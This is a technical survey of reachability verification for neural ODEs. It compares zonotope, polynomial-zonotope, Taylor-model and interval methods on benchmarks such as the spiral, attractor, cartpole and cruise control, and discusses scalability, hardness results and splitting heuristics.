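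| Starting half-width | Horizon | Excess, $\mu=-0.5$ | Excess, $\mu=0$ | Excess, $\mu=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 2% | 5% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 22% | 100% | blows up |

The damped-oscillator test resembles the first row. Even if a polynomial zonotope removed nearly all of the excess in that test, the width would improve by only about 1%. Since $M$ and $r_0$ appear only as a product, doubling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the size of the starting set. The horizon matters most when the dynamics expand. In a contracting system, $q$ never exceeds $Mr_0/(2|\mu|)$, so a long horizon alone does not justify switching to polynomial zonotopes.

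For neural networks, the benefit also disappears when sets are too wide. If the input of a tanh unit varies by $h$ in either direction, the largest possible derivatives give a remainder of $0.385\,h^2$ for a first-order expansion and $h^3/3$ for a second-order one. The second-order remainder is about 12 times smaller at $h = 0.1$ but only 2.3 times smaller at $h = 0.5$, and it is larger beyond $h \approx 1.15$. Second-order polynomialization therefore helps most when sets are wide enough to have noticeable excess but keep the inputs of the hidden units within about half a unit of their centre. For wider sets, a tool has to split the set or fit a polynomial to the whole interval, as Kochdumper and colleagues and Xie and Alanwar do.

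### Polynomial zonotopes or more pieces?

The time saved by using ordinary zonotopes can be used to split the starting set into smaller pieces. On the damped oscillator, halving the set in every coordinate would give 4, 8 and 16 pieces for the three models. If each piece took as long as the whole set did, the total times would be 136, 1,171 and 7,056 seconds. All three are below the polynomial zonotopes' times, and the last is just within the two-hour limit. Each piece would have about half the relative excess of the whole set.

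Polynomial zonotopes can be faster than splitting zonotopes when the excess must shrink by much more. Dividing the excess by $s$ takes about $s$ slices in every direction that contributes to the curvature, or about $s^m$ zonotope runs for $m$ such directions. A tenfold reduction therefore takes about 10 runs if $m = 1$, 100 if $m = 2$ and 1,000 if $m = 3$. If a polynomial run takes ten times as long as a zonotope run and its own remainder is small enough, it takes about as long as splitting in the first case and much less time in the others. Splitting late in the computation takes less work than this count suggests, because the pieces only have to cover the remaining time.

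Graphics processors can favor splitting with ordinary zonotopes, because the pieces are independent and many can be processed at once. For *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the CORA team used batches of ordinary zonotopes with splitting, even though two of its three members, Althoff and Ladner, had helped develop polynomial zonotopes. The competition covers ordinary networks, where one pass through the layers is quick. A neural ODE needs hundreds of time steps, each with a check of the error set, and batching is harder because different pieces may need different numbers of rounds of checking.

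### Using the dependencies afterwards

A polynomial zonotope can be worth computing even if its outline is barely tighter than a zonotope's, because it also records which starting states lead to which end states. In the example $x' = -x + x^2$, the end state without the error set was $0.368\,\alpha_1 + 0.632\,\alpha_1^2$, where $\alpha_1$ is the starting state. The zonotope version is $0.368\,\alpha_1 + 0.316 + 0.316\,\alpha_2$.

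Restricting $\alpha_1$ to starting states between 0.9 and 1 gives end states in $[0.843,\,1]$ for the polynomial form and $[0.331,\,1]$ for the zonotope. The zonotope's range is more than four times as wide, whereas it was only 30% wider for the full starting set. The new factor $\alpha_2$ still covers its whole range, so the zonotope's width relative to the polynomial form's grows as the set of starting states shrinks.

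Polynomial zonotopes help when a user wants to find which starting states led to an unsafe enclosure, or when a later component, such as a neural controller, depends on the same state. They help much less if the next layer immediately replaces them with a convex set.

### Evidence since 2022

A brief search found no later test that compares the two set types directly on neural ODEs. The closest comparison is on analog neural networks, which compute with electronic circuits whose components vary slightly from chip to chip. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) used polynomial zonotopes to prove specifications that ordinary zonotopes could not, because the zonotope enclosure crossed the decision boundary. The zonotope version could use only linear models of the circuits, so it added much more over-approximation in every layer.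 But in one MNIST test the polynomial zonotope contained only 99.1% of the samples, so its guarantee is weaker than soundness, which requires containing all of them.

Ordinary zonotopes are known to perform poorly over long horizons on learned dynamics. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) describes a test in which a trained network predicts a system's next state and each output zonotope becomes the next input, with order reduction to 20 after every step. With three-layer networks, the tightness ratio rose from 1.3 to 4.3 over 33 steps. With eight layers, the median enclosure size passed $10^6$ after 11 steps, and propagation eventually failed in 26 of 60 runs. Polynomial zonotopes, which were not tested, would keep more of the dependencies between steps, but they would also lose terms to the order reduction that limits zonotopes here.

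The gain is awkward to measure because CORA does not compute the volumes of its polynomial zonotopes. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) had to estimate them by sampling points on a grid. Enclosing each set in a box or zonotope first would be easier, but it would discard part of the gain being measured.

### Which one to try first

For most small neural ODEs, a fixed-step zonotope run is the better starting point. It takes the least computation, and if it proves the property, a tighter set is unnecessary. If it returns "unknown", simulated trajectories can show how much tighter the enclosure could be. When they nearly fill the enclosure, the property probably fails or holds only by a small margin, and a polynomial zonotope is unlikely to help much.

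If there is a large gap between the trajectories and the enclosure, doubling the maximum zonotope order tests whether order reduction is responsible, and halving the time step tests whether the step length is. If neither helps, halving the starting set in one direction at a time shows which directions cause the curvature error. If only one does, splitting the starting set into a few slices along it usually takes less computation than using polynomial zonotopes. If three or more do, or if the goal is to find which starting states cause a violation, polynomial zonotopes are the better choice, as long as the state has few enough dimensions for the run to finish.

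## How do zonotope tools compare with other methods on neural ODEs?

Zonotope tools usually enclose small neural ODEs more tightly than interval methods do, but they take longer. There is less evidence on how they compare with Taylor models. In a 2022 test, the Taylor-model tool JuliaReach gave tighter sets than the zonotope tool NNVODE on every nonlinear benchmark and was more than 20 times as fast on the largest one. The later comparisons, from 2025 and 2026, did not include JuliaReach. All of these tests use the same few systems.

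### The benchmark systems

The smallest benchmark is a spiral with two state variables and ten tanh units in its hidden layer. A linear version has the same layers without the tanh. Trajectories of both versions turn, so axis-aligned boxes fit them poorly.

The fixed-point attractor has five state variables and follows

$$x' = \tau x + W\tanh(x), \qquad \tau = -10^{-6}$$

This system is simpler than its dimension suggests. Write $y$ for the first two coordinates and $z$ for the other three. The weights that Sayed and colleagues give for it have a block structure, which turns the equation into

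$$y' = \tau y + A\tanh(z), \qquad z' = \tau z + BA\tanh(z)$$

The combination $z - By$ therefore changes only at the rate $\tau$, which amounts to about one part in 100,000 over ten seconds. Each trajectory stays almost exactly in a plane, so the benchmark tests how a tool handles five coordinates but not how it handles five-dimensional motion.

The cartpole has 12 state variables. Four describe a cart and the pole it balances, and the other eight are the hidden states of a controller that is itself a neural ODE:

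$$h' = -h + \tanh(W^{\text{rec}}h + W^{\text{in}}p + b)$$

Here $p$ holds the four physical states. The controller's output sets a force of up to 10 newtons on the cart. Only the controller's equations are learned, since the cart and pole follow the standard equations of motion. Each coordinate in the starting set is uncertain by only 0.0001 in either direction.

### Taylor models

Flow* and JuliaReach enclose the reachable set in a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an error interval. At each step, they expand the solution in powers of time, drop the terms above a chosen degree and bound what they dropped. The result is sound, as with zonotopes. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which presents the results of a tool competition, lists JuliaReach's main settings as an error tolerance and two degrees, one limiting the powers of time and the other the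 powers of the initial state.

The second degree greatly affects the amount of computation. A polynomial of degree 1 in 12 variables has 13 coefficients, while one of degree 8 can have 125,970 and one of degree 30 about 11 billion. The tool needs such a polynomial for each state variable. With degree 1, the set is a parallelepiped plus a box, which is a zonotope.

### Interval bounds from mixed monotonicity

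With a single state variable, an interval method only has to follow the two ends of the interval, because trajectories never cross. For the scalar example $x' = -x + 2\tanh(x)$, the interval method gives the exact reachable set, whereas one step of conservative linearization gave a set about 2% too wide.

With several variables, the rate of change of one coordinate depends on the others, so the tool must decide whether to use their lower or upper bounds. Mixed monotonicity makes this choice through a decomposition function $g(x, \hat{x})$, which takes two states instead of one. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, set these conditions:

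- $g(x,x) = f(x)$ for every state $x$.
- Component $g_i$ never decreases when any $x_j$ other than $x_i$ increases.
- Component $g_i$ never increases when any $\hat{x}_j$ increases.

The tool then simulates a single trajectory of a system with twice as many variables:

$$x' = g(x,\hat{x}), \qquad \hat{x}' = g(\hat{x},x)$$

It starts $x$ at the lower corner of the box and $\hat{x}$ at the upper corner. At every later time, $x$ gives the lower bound and $\hat{x}$ gives the upper bound. TIRA, an interval reachability toolbox, implements this method, and TNODEV uses it by default.

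The rotation $x' = y$, $y' = -x$ shows the weakness of the method. A larger $y$ speeds up $x$, so the lower bound on $x$ uses the lower bound on $y$. But a larger $x$ slows down $y$, so the lower bound on $y$ has to use the upper bound on $x$. The widths of the two intervals then satisfy

$$w_x' = w_y, \qquad w_y' = w_x$$

If the widths start out equal, both grow like $e^t$. After one revolution they are $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$ times as large, which is also the limit for repeated boxing as the step size goes to zero. Solving the larger system in a single run therefore doesn't avoid the wrapping effect.

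Constructing $g$ requires bounds on the Jacobian of $f$ over the whole reachable tube. If an off-diagonal derivative can change sign within the tube, the method adds a linear correction to keep the sign constant, which loosens the bounds further. Sayed and colleagues obtain the tube from CORA, so their interval method begins with a zonotope computation. The final bounds are sound if the numerical solver introduces no significant error.

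### Statistical tubes

GoTube (Gruenbacher et al., 2022) samples trajectories and encloses them in a tube of balls. It combines the samples with bounds on how fast nearby trajectories can separate, and enlarges the balls until it reaches the user's chosen confidence level. At 99% confidence, up to one run in a hundred may return a tube that misses some trajectory. The user cannot tell from the tube whether it does, so GoTube's result is not a proof. Sayed and colleagues consider such tubes suitable for monitoring a running system but not for safety-critical verification.

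### The 2022 comparison

In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran NNVODE, Flow*, JuliaReach and GoTube on one desktop computer, with a two-hour limit per run. NNVODE's nonlinear runs used zonotopes with a fixed step size. The spiral rows below are for the widest of three starting sets.

| System | Time horizon | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 s | 3.7 s | no result | 7.2 s | 7.3 s |
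| Nonlinear spiral | 10 s | timed out | 106.5 s | 41.9 s | 46.2 s |
| Attractor | 0.5 s | timed out | 13.6 s | 1.9 s | 1.3 s |
| Attractor | 10 s | timed out | 140.2 s | 28.4 s | 7.5 s |
| Cartpole | 0.1 s | timed out | 183.0 s | 3.2 s | 67.9 s |
| Cartpole | 2 s | timed out | 3,065.7 s | 35.5 s | 834.7 s |

The times reported by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues don't quite support their claim that JuliaReach is the fastest tool on every benchmark. Flow* was faster on the linear spiral, and NNVODE was almost four times as fast as JuliaReach on the 10-second attractor run. But on the cartpole, JuliaReach was about 24 times as fast as NNVODE over 2 seconds and 86 times as fast as GoTube.

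JuliaReach also produced the smallest sets in every test except the linear spiral. GoTube's sets were the largest in most cases, and the gap grew with the complexity of the model. One reason may be its setting $\mu = 1.5$, which allows a ball's radius to be 50% larger than the greatest distance found by sampling. In these tests, GoTube was slower than the two sound tools that finished, and its guarantee was weaker. But GoTube was designed for longer time horizons, and no run here exceeded 10 seconds.

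Flow* timed out on every nonlinear neural ODE, perhaps largely because of its settings. For the 0.1-second cartpole run, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues set its polynomial degree to 30. No computer could finish that run in two hours unless Flow* discarded nearly all of the 11 billion possible terms. The shortest attractor run still timed out with a degree of 8 and only 50 time steps, so Flow* also seems to have had trouble with the tanh functions themselves.

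By contrast, JuliaReach ran its Taylor models with degree 1 in the initial state and degree 5 in time, so its sets had no curvature. Its tighter results must therefore have come from how it integrates over time and bounds its errors, not from the ability of Taylor models to represent curved sets.

The cartpole gap may have a similar explanation. Conservative linearization needs bounds on the second derivatives of all 12 components. Each component has 78 distinct second derivatives, so each check of the error set needs up to 936 interval formulas. JuliaReach instead computes its expansion by running the equations on truncated polynomials, without writing out these formulas.

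Manzanas Lopez and colleagues caution that they are not experts on every tool. They tried three to five combinations of settings per benchmark and kept the best result. A specialist might have got Flow* to finish, or narrowed the gap between NNVODE and JuliaReach. The 2022 times are therefore better evidence of what an ordinary user could expect at the time than of what each method can do.

### The 2025 comparison with intervals

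Sayed and colleagues compared three versions of mixed monotonicity with CORA and NNV 2.0, the successor to NNVODE. They enclosed the nonlinear spiral at 1 second and the attractor at 2 seconds. Lower scores in the table mean tighter sets. The attractor's scores are for its first two coordinates.

| Method | Spiral: score | Spiral: time | Attractor: score | Attractor: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, full set | 1.61 | 19.64 s | 1.33 | 13.22 s |
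| CORA, boundary only | 1.15 | 70.83 s | 1.18 | 109.1 s |
| NNV 2.0 | 1.71 | 17.25 s | 2.52 | 11.98 s |
| Intervals, single step | 24.59 | 0.66 s | 2.29 | 0.83 s |
| Intervals, incremental | 24.59 | 63.13 s | 2.29 | 25.41 s |
| Intervals, boundary only | 12.05 | 2.84 s | 2.29 | 7.06 s |

On the spiral, the single-step interval method was 30 times as fast as CORA's full-set run, but its score was 15 times as high, and higher scores mean looser bounds. The interval method did much better on the attractor, where it scored slightly lower than NNV in one pair of coordinates. In the third and fourth coordinates, NNV was far looser, with a score of 8.74, compared with 2.30 for the interval method and 1.11 for CORA.

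The incremental version stops at intermediate times and restarts from the box it has reached. It took up to 96 times as long as the single-step version but gave the same scores. The larger system is a differential equation, so restarting it doesn't change the result unless the tool also tightens the Jacobian bounds for each time interval and those tighter bounds change the decomposition function.

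Trajectories of a neural ODE never meet, so the flow carries the boundary of the starting set onto the boundary of the reachable set. The boundary versions therefore only have to enclose the states reachable from the faces of the starting box. Each face has zero width in one direction, which reduces the approximation error. But a box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ faces, and CORA took almost as long on each one as on the full set, about 18 seconds per edge on the spiral and 11 seconds per face on the attractor.

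Some of the speed-ups Sayed and colleagues quote mix these versions. They say the single-step method was 25 times as fast as CORA and six times as fast as NNV on the spiral. Those ratios match the boundary version's time of 2.84 seconds, but the single-step time gives ratios of 30 and 26. For the attractor, they say the single-step method was 131 times as fast as CORA, but this compares it with CORA's boundary run. It was 16 times as fast as CORA's full-set run.

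### The 2026 comparison

In their June 2026 paper on TNODEV, Sayed and colleagues repeated the comparison but measured each enclosure by the side of a cube with the same volume, which gives a mean width per coordinate.

| Tool | Spiral: mean width | Spiral: time | Attractor: mean width | Attractor: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV (intervals) | 2.031 | 0.30 s | 0.030 | 0.32 s |
| NNV 2.0 | 0.507 | 4.20 s | 0.040 | 2.16 s |
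| CORA (zonotopes) | 0.467 | 24.99 s | 0.022 | 12.34 s |

Rotation can account for nearly all of the interval method's excess width on the spiral. The interval method's mean width was 4.3 times CORA's, and in the pure rotation example the widths grow by that factor after a turn of about 84 degrees. The spiral's starting set is centred at $(2, 0)$, and TNODEV later proved, by splitting this set, that every trajectory ends with a first coordinate of at most 0.1 and a second of at least 1.2, so each must have turned roughly a quarter of a circle. After a full revolution, the interval result would be useless unless the starting set were split.

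### Are the 2026 widths comparable?

The three widths don't all measure the same thing. TNODEV's enclosure is a box, and CORA's volume is that of its zonotope. For NNV, Sayed and colleagues measured the smallest box around the star set, because exact volumes are hard to compute in higher dimensions. The box makes NNV's set look larger than it is.

On the spiral, this could explain the entire difference between NNV and CORA. NNV's width is 8.6% larger than CORA's, and drawing an upright box around a square tilted by only five degrees adds about as much to its width. The comparison between NNV and TNODEV is fairer because both widths describe boxes, and NNV's box is a quarter as wide as TNODEV's.

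On the attractor, NNV's set is loose. The box around it has a mean width of 0.040, while TNODEV computed a box with a mean width of 0.030 that contains every reachable state. The smallest box around the true reachable set is therefore no wider than 0.030 on average, so at least a quarter of the mean width of NNV's box is excess.

CORA's lead on the attractor is less certain for the kind of property TNODEV checks there. The safe set is a box, so the check depends on the range of each coordinate. A slanted zonotope can have a small volume and still extend far along every axis. CORA's mean width of 0.022 therefore doesn't show whether the box around its zonotope would be narrower than TNODEV's.

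### Is NNV an independent rival to CORA?

The comparison labels NNV's enclosures as star sets, but NNV calls CORA's zonotope algorithms for nonlinear ODE blocks, so the two rows show the same kind of method run in different ways. NNV was about six times as fast as CORA on both benchmarks, and the most likely cause is settings such as the time step. In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues measured a larger difference between settings, with adaptive zonotopes taking 17 times as long as fixed-step ones on the smallest damped oscillator.

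The 2025 times support this explanation. NNV was then only 10 to 14% faster than CORA. By 2026, NNV's times had fallen from 17.25 to 4.20 seconds on the spiral and from 11.98 to 2.16 seconds on the attractor. CORA's times barely improved on one benchmark and got longer on the other. A faster computer would have helped both tools, so NNV probably ran with different settings or in a different version. Neither comparison measures how star sets would perform on a nonlinear neural ODE without zonotopes.

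### Does the interval time include the tube?

TNODEV's time of 0.30 seconds on the spiral probably excludes computing the CORA tube that the method needs. A CORA run with the settings in the table would take 25 seconds on its own. Sayed and colleagues' list of the work in one interval call includes the Jacobian bounds, the construction of the decomposition function and the simulation, but not the tube.

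Their longer runs, which split the starting set into pieces, support the same conclusion. The nonlinear spiral took 3.6 seconds per interval call (10.78 seconds for three), and the attractor took 3.8 seconds per call. These times include some simulation and other overhead, but the linear spiral had similar overhead and took only 0.22 seconds per call over 29 calls. A linear system has the same Jacobian everywhere, so it needs no tube. The cartpole results make the conclusion less clear, because 2,037 calls took under three minutes, though many ran in parallel.

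If a single query needs a full CORA run first, the interval method saves no time. That run already gives a set at the final time, and on the spiral this set is much tighter than the interval result. The interval method is useful when many queries can reuse one tube. A tube for the whole starting set is also valid for every subset of it.

For a tanh network, the tool could work without the tube. The slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1, so the weights alone give bounds on the Jacobian that hold everywhere. These bounds are looser, but computing them takes almost no time. A comparison that reported the tube's time separately, or used these global bounds, would show more clearly how fast the interval method is.

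### What does ARCH-COMP add?

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition between reachability tools, and one of its categories covers neural network control. The latest results are in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026). EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), the list of the workshop's papers, gives four tools and 12 benchmarks for that year, with CORA and CROWN-Reach among the tools. Five tools took part in 2025:

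| Tool | How it encloses the physical system | How it handles the network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models, using Flow* | Linear bounds |
| immrax | Intervals or polytopes | Linear bounds |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models | Zonotopes |
| NNV | CORA's methods for nonlinear systems | Star sets |

The organizers do not rank the tools. Most of the benchmarks pair a trained controller with known equations of motion. For example, the unicycle's position changes according to $x_1' = x_4\cos(x_3)$, which contains no network. As in the earlier control experiments, the controller usually holds its output constant between readings. Flow* had timeouts in 2022 but is still in use here as part of CROWN-Reach, where it doesn't have to integrate a network inside the derivative.

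CORA's 2025 results cover 23 problems across the 12 benchmarks. CORA proved the property in 14, found a violation in seven and left two undecided. One of the 14 proofs, for a cartpole, required shrinking the starting set to 40% of its intended width. This cartpole has four state variables and known physics, so its result is weak evidence about the 12-variable neural ODE of the same name. In one of the undecided problems, a spacecraft docking task, the enclosure blew up although the simulated trajectories looked stable.

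In 2022, NNVODE took 834.7 seconds to analyze a neural ODE cartpole with 12 state variables over a 2-second horizon. CORA verified a quadrotor, also with 12 state variables, over 5 seconds in 30.4 seconds, even though six of the variables started with an uncertainty of ±0.4, 4,000 times the cartpole's. The times are not directly comparable because the hardware, software and methods all differ, but they suggest that the number of state variables was not the main reason the cartpole took so long.

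The closest match to a neural ODE in the competition comes from the way immrax treats the benchmarks. It doesn't support controllers that hold their output between readings, so it assumes that the network responds to the state at every moment. If the physical system is $x' = f(x,u)$ and the controller is $N$, immrax analyses

$$x' = f(x, N(x))$$

which has a network inside the derivative. But this is a different system from the one the other tools analyse. According to the 2025 competition report, the change led to different results on the single pendulum and attitude control benchmarks, so even these runs cannot show whether intervals or zonotopes work better on a neural ODE.

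## How large a model can be verified, and what extends the limit?

For tools that enclose the exact solution, the size of model that can be verified depends mainly on whether the ODE block is linear. In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified image classifiers with ODE blocks of 676, 1,690 and 2,704 state variables, but none of those blocks contained an activation function. The nonlinear models used to test NNVODE and TNODEV have two to twelve state variables. The largest is the cartpole, and only eight of its twelve equations are learned.

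### Image classifiers with linear blocks

Each of these classifiers passes an MNIST image through two convolutional layers with ReLU, a linear ODE block and a final linear layer that gives ten scores. The block follows $x' = Ax + b$ up to a fixed time $t_f$, so it maps each state $x$ to $Mx + c$. Sayed and colleagues obtain $M$ and $c$ together from one matrix exponential:

$$\exp\left(\begin{pmatrix} A & b\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} t_f\right) = \begin{pmatrix} M & c\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

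The tool computes this once per network and reuses it for every image.

A 2026 test used the first 50 MNIST test images, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. NNV 2.0 carried star sets through the whole classifier. The interval version used NNV for the layers outside the ODE block but enclosed the states in axis-aligned boxes before and after that block.

| ODE states | Method | Images proved robust | Time per image |
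|---|---|---|---|
| 676 | Star sets (NNV 2.0) | 49 of 50 | 10.83 s |
| 676 | Intervals (TNODEV) | 29 of 50 | 2.20 s |
| 1,690 | Star sets (NNV 2.0) | 50 of 50 | 166.4 s |
| 1,690 | Intervals (TNODEV) | 30 of 50 | 0.83 s |

Intervals were about 5 and 200 times as fast, but they left 20 more images undecided on each network. If the box entering the block has half-widths $r$, the smallest box around the result has half-widths $|M|r$, with absolute values taken entry by entry. On typical images this multiplied the total width by about 7 on the smaller network and 8 on the larger one. When the permitted change doubled to 1, intervals could prove only one image in 50 on either network. In 2022, star sets had proved 48 and 50 out of 50 at that setting, on a different sample of images. (Sayed and colleagues quote 49 for the first figure, but the 2022 table gives 96%.)

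Sayed and colleagues also tried a slower method of computing the box that enters the block, solving a linear program for each coordinate. This verified no additional images, and they conclude that the entire loss occurs inside the block. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because both methods discard information about how the block's inputs vary together.

Part of the loss looks easy to avoid. The final layer is linear, so the score of class $y$ minus the score of class $j$ is $(w_y - w_j)\cdot(Mx + c)$ plus a constant, where $w_y$ and $w_j$ are rows of the final weight matrix. A tool could multiply $w_y - w_j$ by $M$ first and then bound only this difference, which would give its exact range over the input box without enclosing the block's output in another box. Sayed and colleagues instead suggest adding zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes for these blocks, but ordinary zonotopes would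 be enough because the blocks are linear.

The interval times do not apply to nonlinear blocks. When Sayed and colleagues applied mixed monotonicity, their general method, to the same linear blocks, it verified no images when all pixels varied. When only one pixel varied, it took about 26 minutes per image.

For star sets, the number of uncertain inputs can affect verification time more than the number of ODE states. In 2022 tests with the same ODE block, verifying the 676-state classifier took 13.95 seconds per image when all 784 pixels could change by 0.5, but 1.94 seconds when only 80 pixels could change by 2.55.

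### Do 676 states mean 676 dimensions?

The size of these blocks also overstates how complicated their motion is. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list each convolutional classifier's ODE block as a layer of ten units followed by a layer that restores the full dimension. The rate of change is therefore always a fixed vector plus a combination of ten others. With $h = W_1x + b_1$ for the values of the ten units, the block satisfies

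$$h' = W_1W_2\,h + W_1b_2, \qquad x' = W_2h + b_2$$

The first equation is a closed linear system in ten variables. The full state only adds up its effects.

The same substitution works with tanh. The hidden values then follow $h' = W_1W_2\tanh(h) + W_1b_2$, and the state at time $t$ is

$$x(t) = x(0) + W_2\int_0^t \tanh\big(h(s)\big)\,ds + t\,b_2$$

A nonlinear block with 676 states and ten hidden units would thus need a nonlinear analysis in about 20 variables, ten for the hidden values and ten for the integrals. That is far fewer than 676, but still more than the cartpole has. Neither Manzanas Lopez and colleagues nor Sayed and colleagues report such a test. The reduction helps only if the hidden layer is narrower than the state, so it would not help with the nonlinear spiral, which has two states and ten hidden units.

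### The cruise-control case

The clearest measurement of what nonlinearity costs comes from the 2022 cruise-control study. A car with a neural controller follows another car that suddenly brakes. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and over 5 seconds the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues paired the same controller with three models of the cars' motion:

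| Model of the cars | Time to verify |
|---|---|
| Linear neural ODE | 0.86 s |
| Original equations of the benchmark | 14.9 s |
| Nonlinear neural ODE | 998.7 s |

NNVODE proved all three safe, and the three enclosures were similar in size. The nonlinear neural ODE took about 1,160 times as long to verify as the linear one and 67 times as long as the original equations. The controller was the same throughout, so the difference in time must come from the model of the cars.

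The learned part of the nonlinear model is small. It passes four of the eight state variables through ten tanh units and then four more. Its four outputs have only 40 distinct second derivatives in total, too few to account for the 998.7 seconds by number alone, but the nested tanh formulas are long and the tool has to bound them again at every time step.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also generated six random models, each with two nonlinear ODE blocks of two to five states. With an input uncertainty of 0.02, the smallest took 3.4 seconds and the largest 115.4. The two largest models have blocks of the same size, yet at an uncertainty of 0.04 one took 1,226.3 seconds and the other 243.6, so the weights can affect the running time as much as the dimension does.

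### What grows with the dimension?

Three quantities grow quickly with the number of states $n$ in a nonlinear block. A tool that treats the network as a list of ordinary equations must bound $n^2(n+1)/2$ distinct second derivatives whenever it checks an error set. Each time step adds at least $n$ generators with $n$ entries each. Halving the starting set once in every coordinate produces $2^n$ pieces.

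| States | Second derivatives | Generator entries added in 100 steps, without order reduction | Pieces after one halving per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 400 | 4 |
| 5 | 75 | 2,500 | 32 |
| 12 | 936 | 14,400 | 4,096 |
| 676 | 155 million | 46 million | about $10^{203}$ |
| 1,690 | 2.4 billion | 286 million | about $10^{509}$ |

Conservative polynomialization needs third derivatives, and their number grows with the fourth power of the state dimension $n$. There are 4,368 for 12 states and about 35 billion for 676. A linear block's second and third derivatives are zero, and with a known constant input the block adds no generators, so most of its computation is ordinary matrix arithmetic.

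The counts in the first two columns depend on how current tools work, and better methods could reduce them. For a two-layer network, summing the remainder over the hidden units avoids writing out 155 million formulas, and order reduction caps the number of generators. The number of pieces is harder to control, since a tool can keep it small only if most coordinates don't need splitting.

### Is the difficulty fundamental?

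Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study how hard verification is for any possible method. They focus on a ReLU network $N$ with four inputs, four outputs and at most four units per layer, applied repeatedly to its own output: $x_{k+1} = N(x_k)$. They prove that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by storing the machine's memory in the digits of its state variables.

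Suppose a user asks whether some starting point in one box can reach another box. The difficulty depends on the limit $T$ on the number of steps:

- **$T$ written as a row of $T$ marks.** The problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.
- **$T$ written in binary.** A short input can now ask about a huge number of steps, and the problem is NEXP-complete, which provably rules out any polynomial-time algorithm.
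- **No limit.** The problem is undecidable, so no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

Bournez and colleagues state the same three results for neural ODEs with five state variables. They assume a piecewise affine right-hand side, made up of linear pieces with offsets, that can change at every whole unit of time. They also replace the exact solution with a numerical scheme of step size 1, which applies the linear part and the activation function one after the other.

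Their proof of this last step has a gap. It uses a lemma that requires every layer to have an invertible weight matrix and leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU with a small positive slope for negative inputs. Such a network always maps different states to different states. The lemma therefore doesn't apply to the network that simulates the Turing machine, which can map two different states to the same one because one of its coordinates keeps only the larger of two numbers.

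A simpler argument gives hardness for a different numerical scheme. Take the neural ODE $x' = N(x) - x$ and solve it with Euler's method, which adds the step size times the current rate of change. With a step of 1, this gives

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \big(N(x_k) - x_k\big) = N(x_k)$$

The numerical solution is exactly the iterated network, so all three results apply to it. Four state variables are enough for them to hold, even if the right-hand side doesn't change with time.

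This argument depends on the large step, because the exact trajectories of $x' = N(x) - x$ never merge and so cannot reproduce a network that sends two states to one. Bournez and colleagues leave open whether a continuous neural ODE with a piecewise-affine right-hand side can simulate a Turing machine. Their hardness result for tanh, which allows a small tolerance in the answer, covers ordinary and iterated networks, but they do not extend it to neural ODEs.

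The theorem of Bournez and colleagues is a worst-case result, so it doesn't by itself explain why verification gets harder as the integration time grows, as they suggest it does. Their network reads each digit of its memory by multiplying a number by four and removing the leading digit, so small differences grow fourfold each time, or by a factor of about $10^{12}$ after 20 digits. In a trained model whose trajectories converge, small differences shrink instead. The theorem also applies to methods that must always return yes or no, whereas a zonotope tool may return "unknown". It does show that a small state dimension alone doesn't make every case easy.

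### Splitting where it matters

When TNODEV cannot prove a property, it cuts the starting box in two along one coordinate and tries to prove the property on each half. It repeats this until it has succeeded on every piece or exhausted its budget. The pieces are independent, so several processor cores can work on them at once.

The simplest rule cuts the widest coordinate. Sayed and colleagues compare it with a rule that also considers sensitivity. For a box with half-widths $r_i$, it cuts the coordinate with the largest score

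$$s_i = r_i \cdot \max_k |J_{ki}|$$

where $|J_{ki}|$ is the largest possible size, anywhere in the box, of the derivative of the $k$-th rate of change with respect to $x_i$. The score needs bounds on the Jacobian but no extra reachability computation.

| Model | States | Widest coordinate | Most sensitive coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 5 iterations, 15.6 s | 3 iterations, 10.8 s |
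| Attractor | 5 | 17 iterations, 53.8 s | 9 iterations, 34.5 s |
| Cruise control, linear | 8 | 15 iterations, 4.8 min | 7 iterations, 2.7 min |
| Cruise control, nonlinear | 8 | 41 iterations, 20.0 min | 37 iterations, 29.6 min |
| Cartpole | 12 | 2,037 iterations, 2.7 min | 63 iterations, 56 s |

On the cartpole, the number of proved pieces fell from 1,019 to 32. All twelve coordinates start with the same width, so the first rule gives no good basis for choosing among them. Its 1,019 pieces are about what ten rounds of halving would produce ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$), while 32 is $2^5$, so five rounds in well-chosen directions were apparently enough. The starting set was tiny, though, with an uncertainty of 0.0001 in each coordinate, and a wider one could need many more cuts.

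On the cartpole, the number of iterations fell by a factor of 32, but the time fell by a factor of only 2.9. Parallel processing probably explains much of the difference, because 2,037 small jobs keep a 16-core processor busier than 63 do. It may also explain why the sensitivity rule took 48% longer on the nonlinear cruise-control model despite using four fewer iterations. Sayed and colleagues had widened the range of starting speeds in that benchmark because a single enclosure was enough to prove the original version.

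The score measures how strongly a coordinate affects the current rates of change, but the property concerns the final state. A coordinate that acts slowly through several others can therefore have a low score and still cause much of the final excess.

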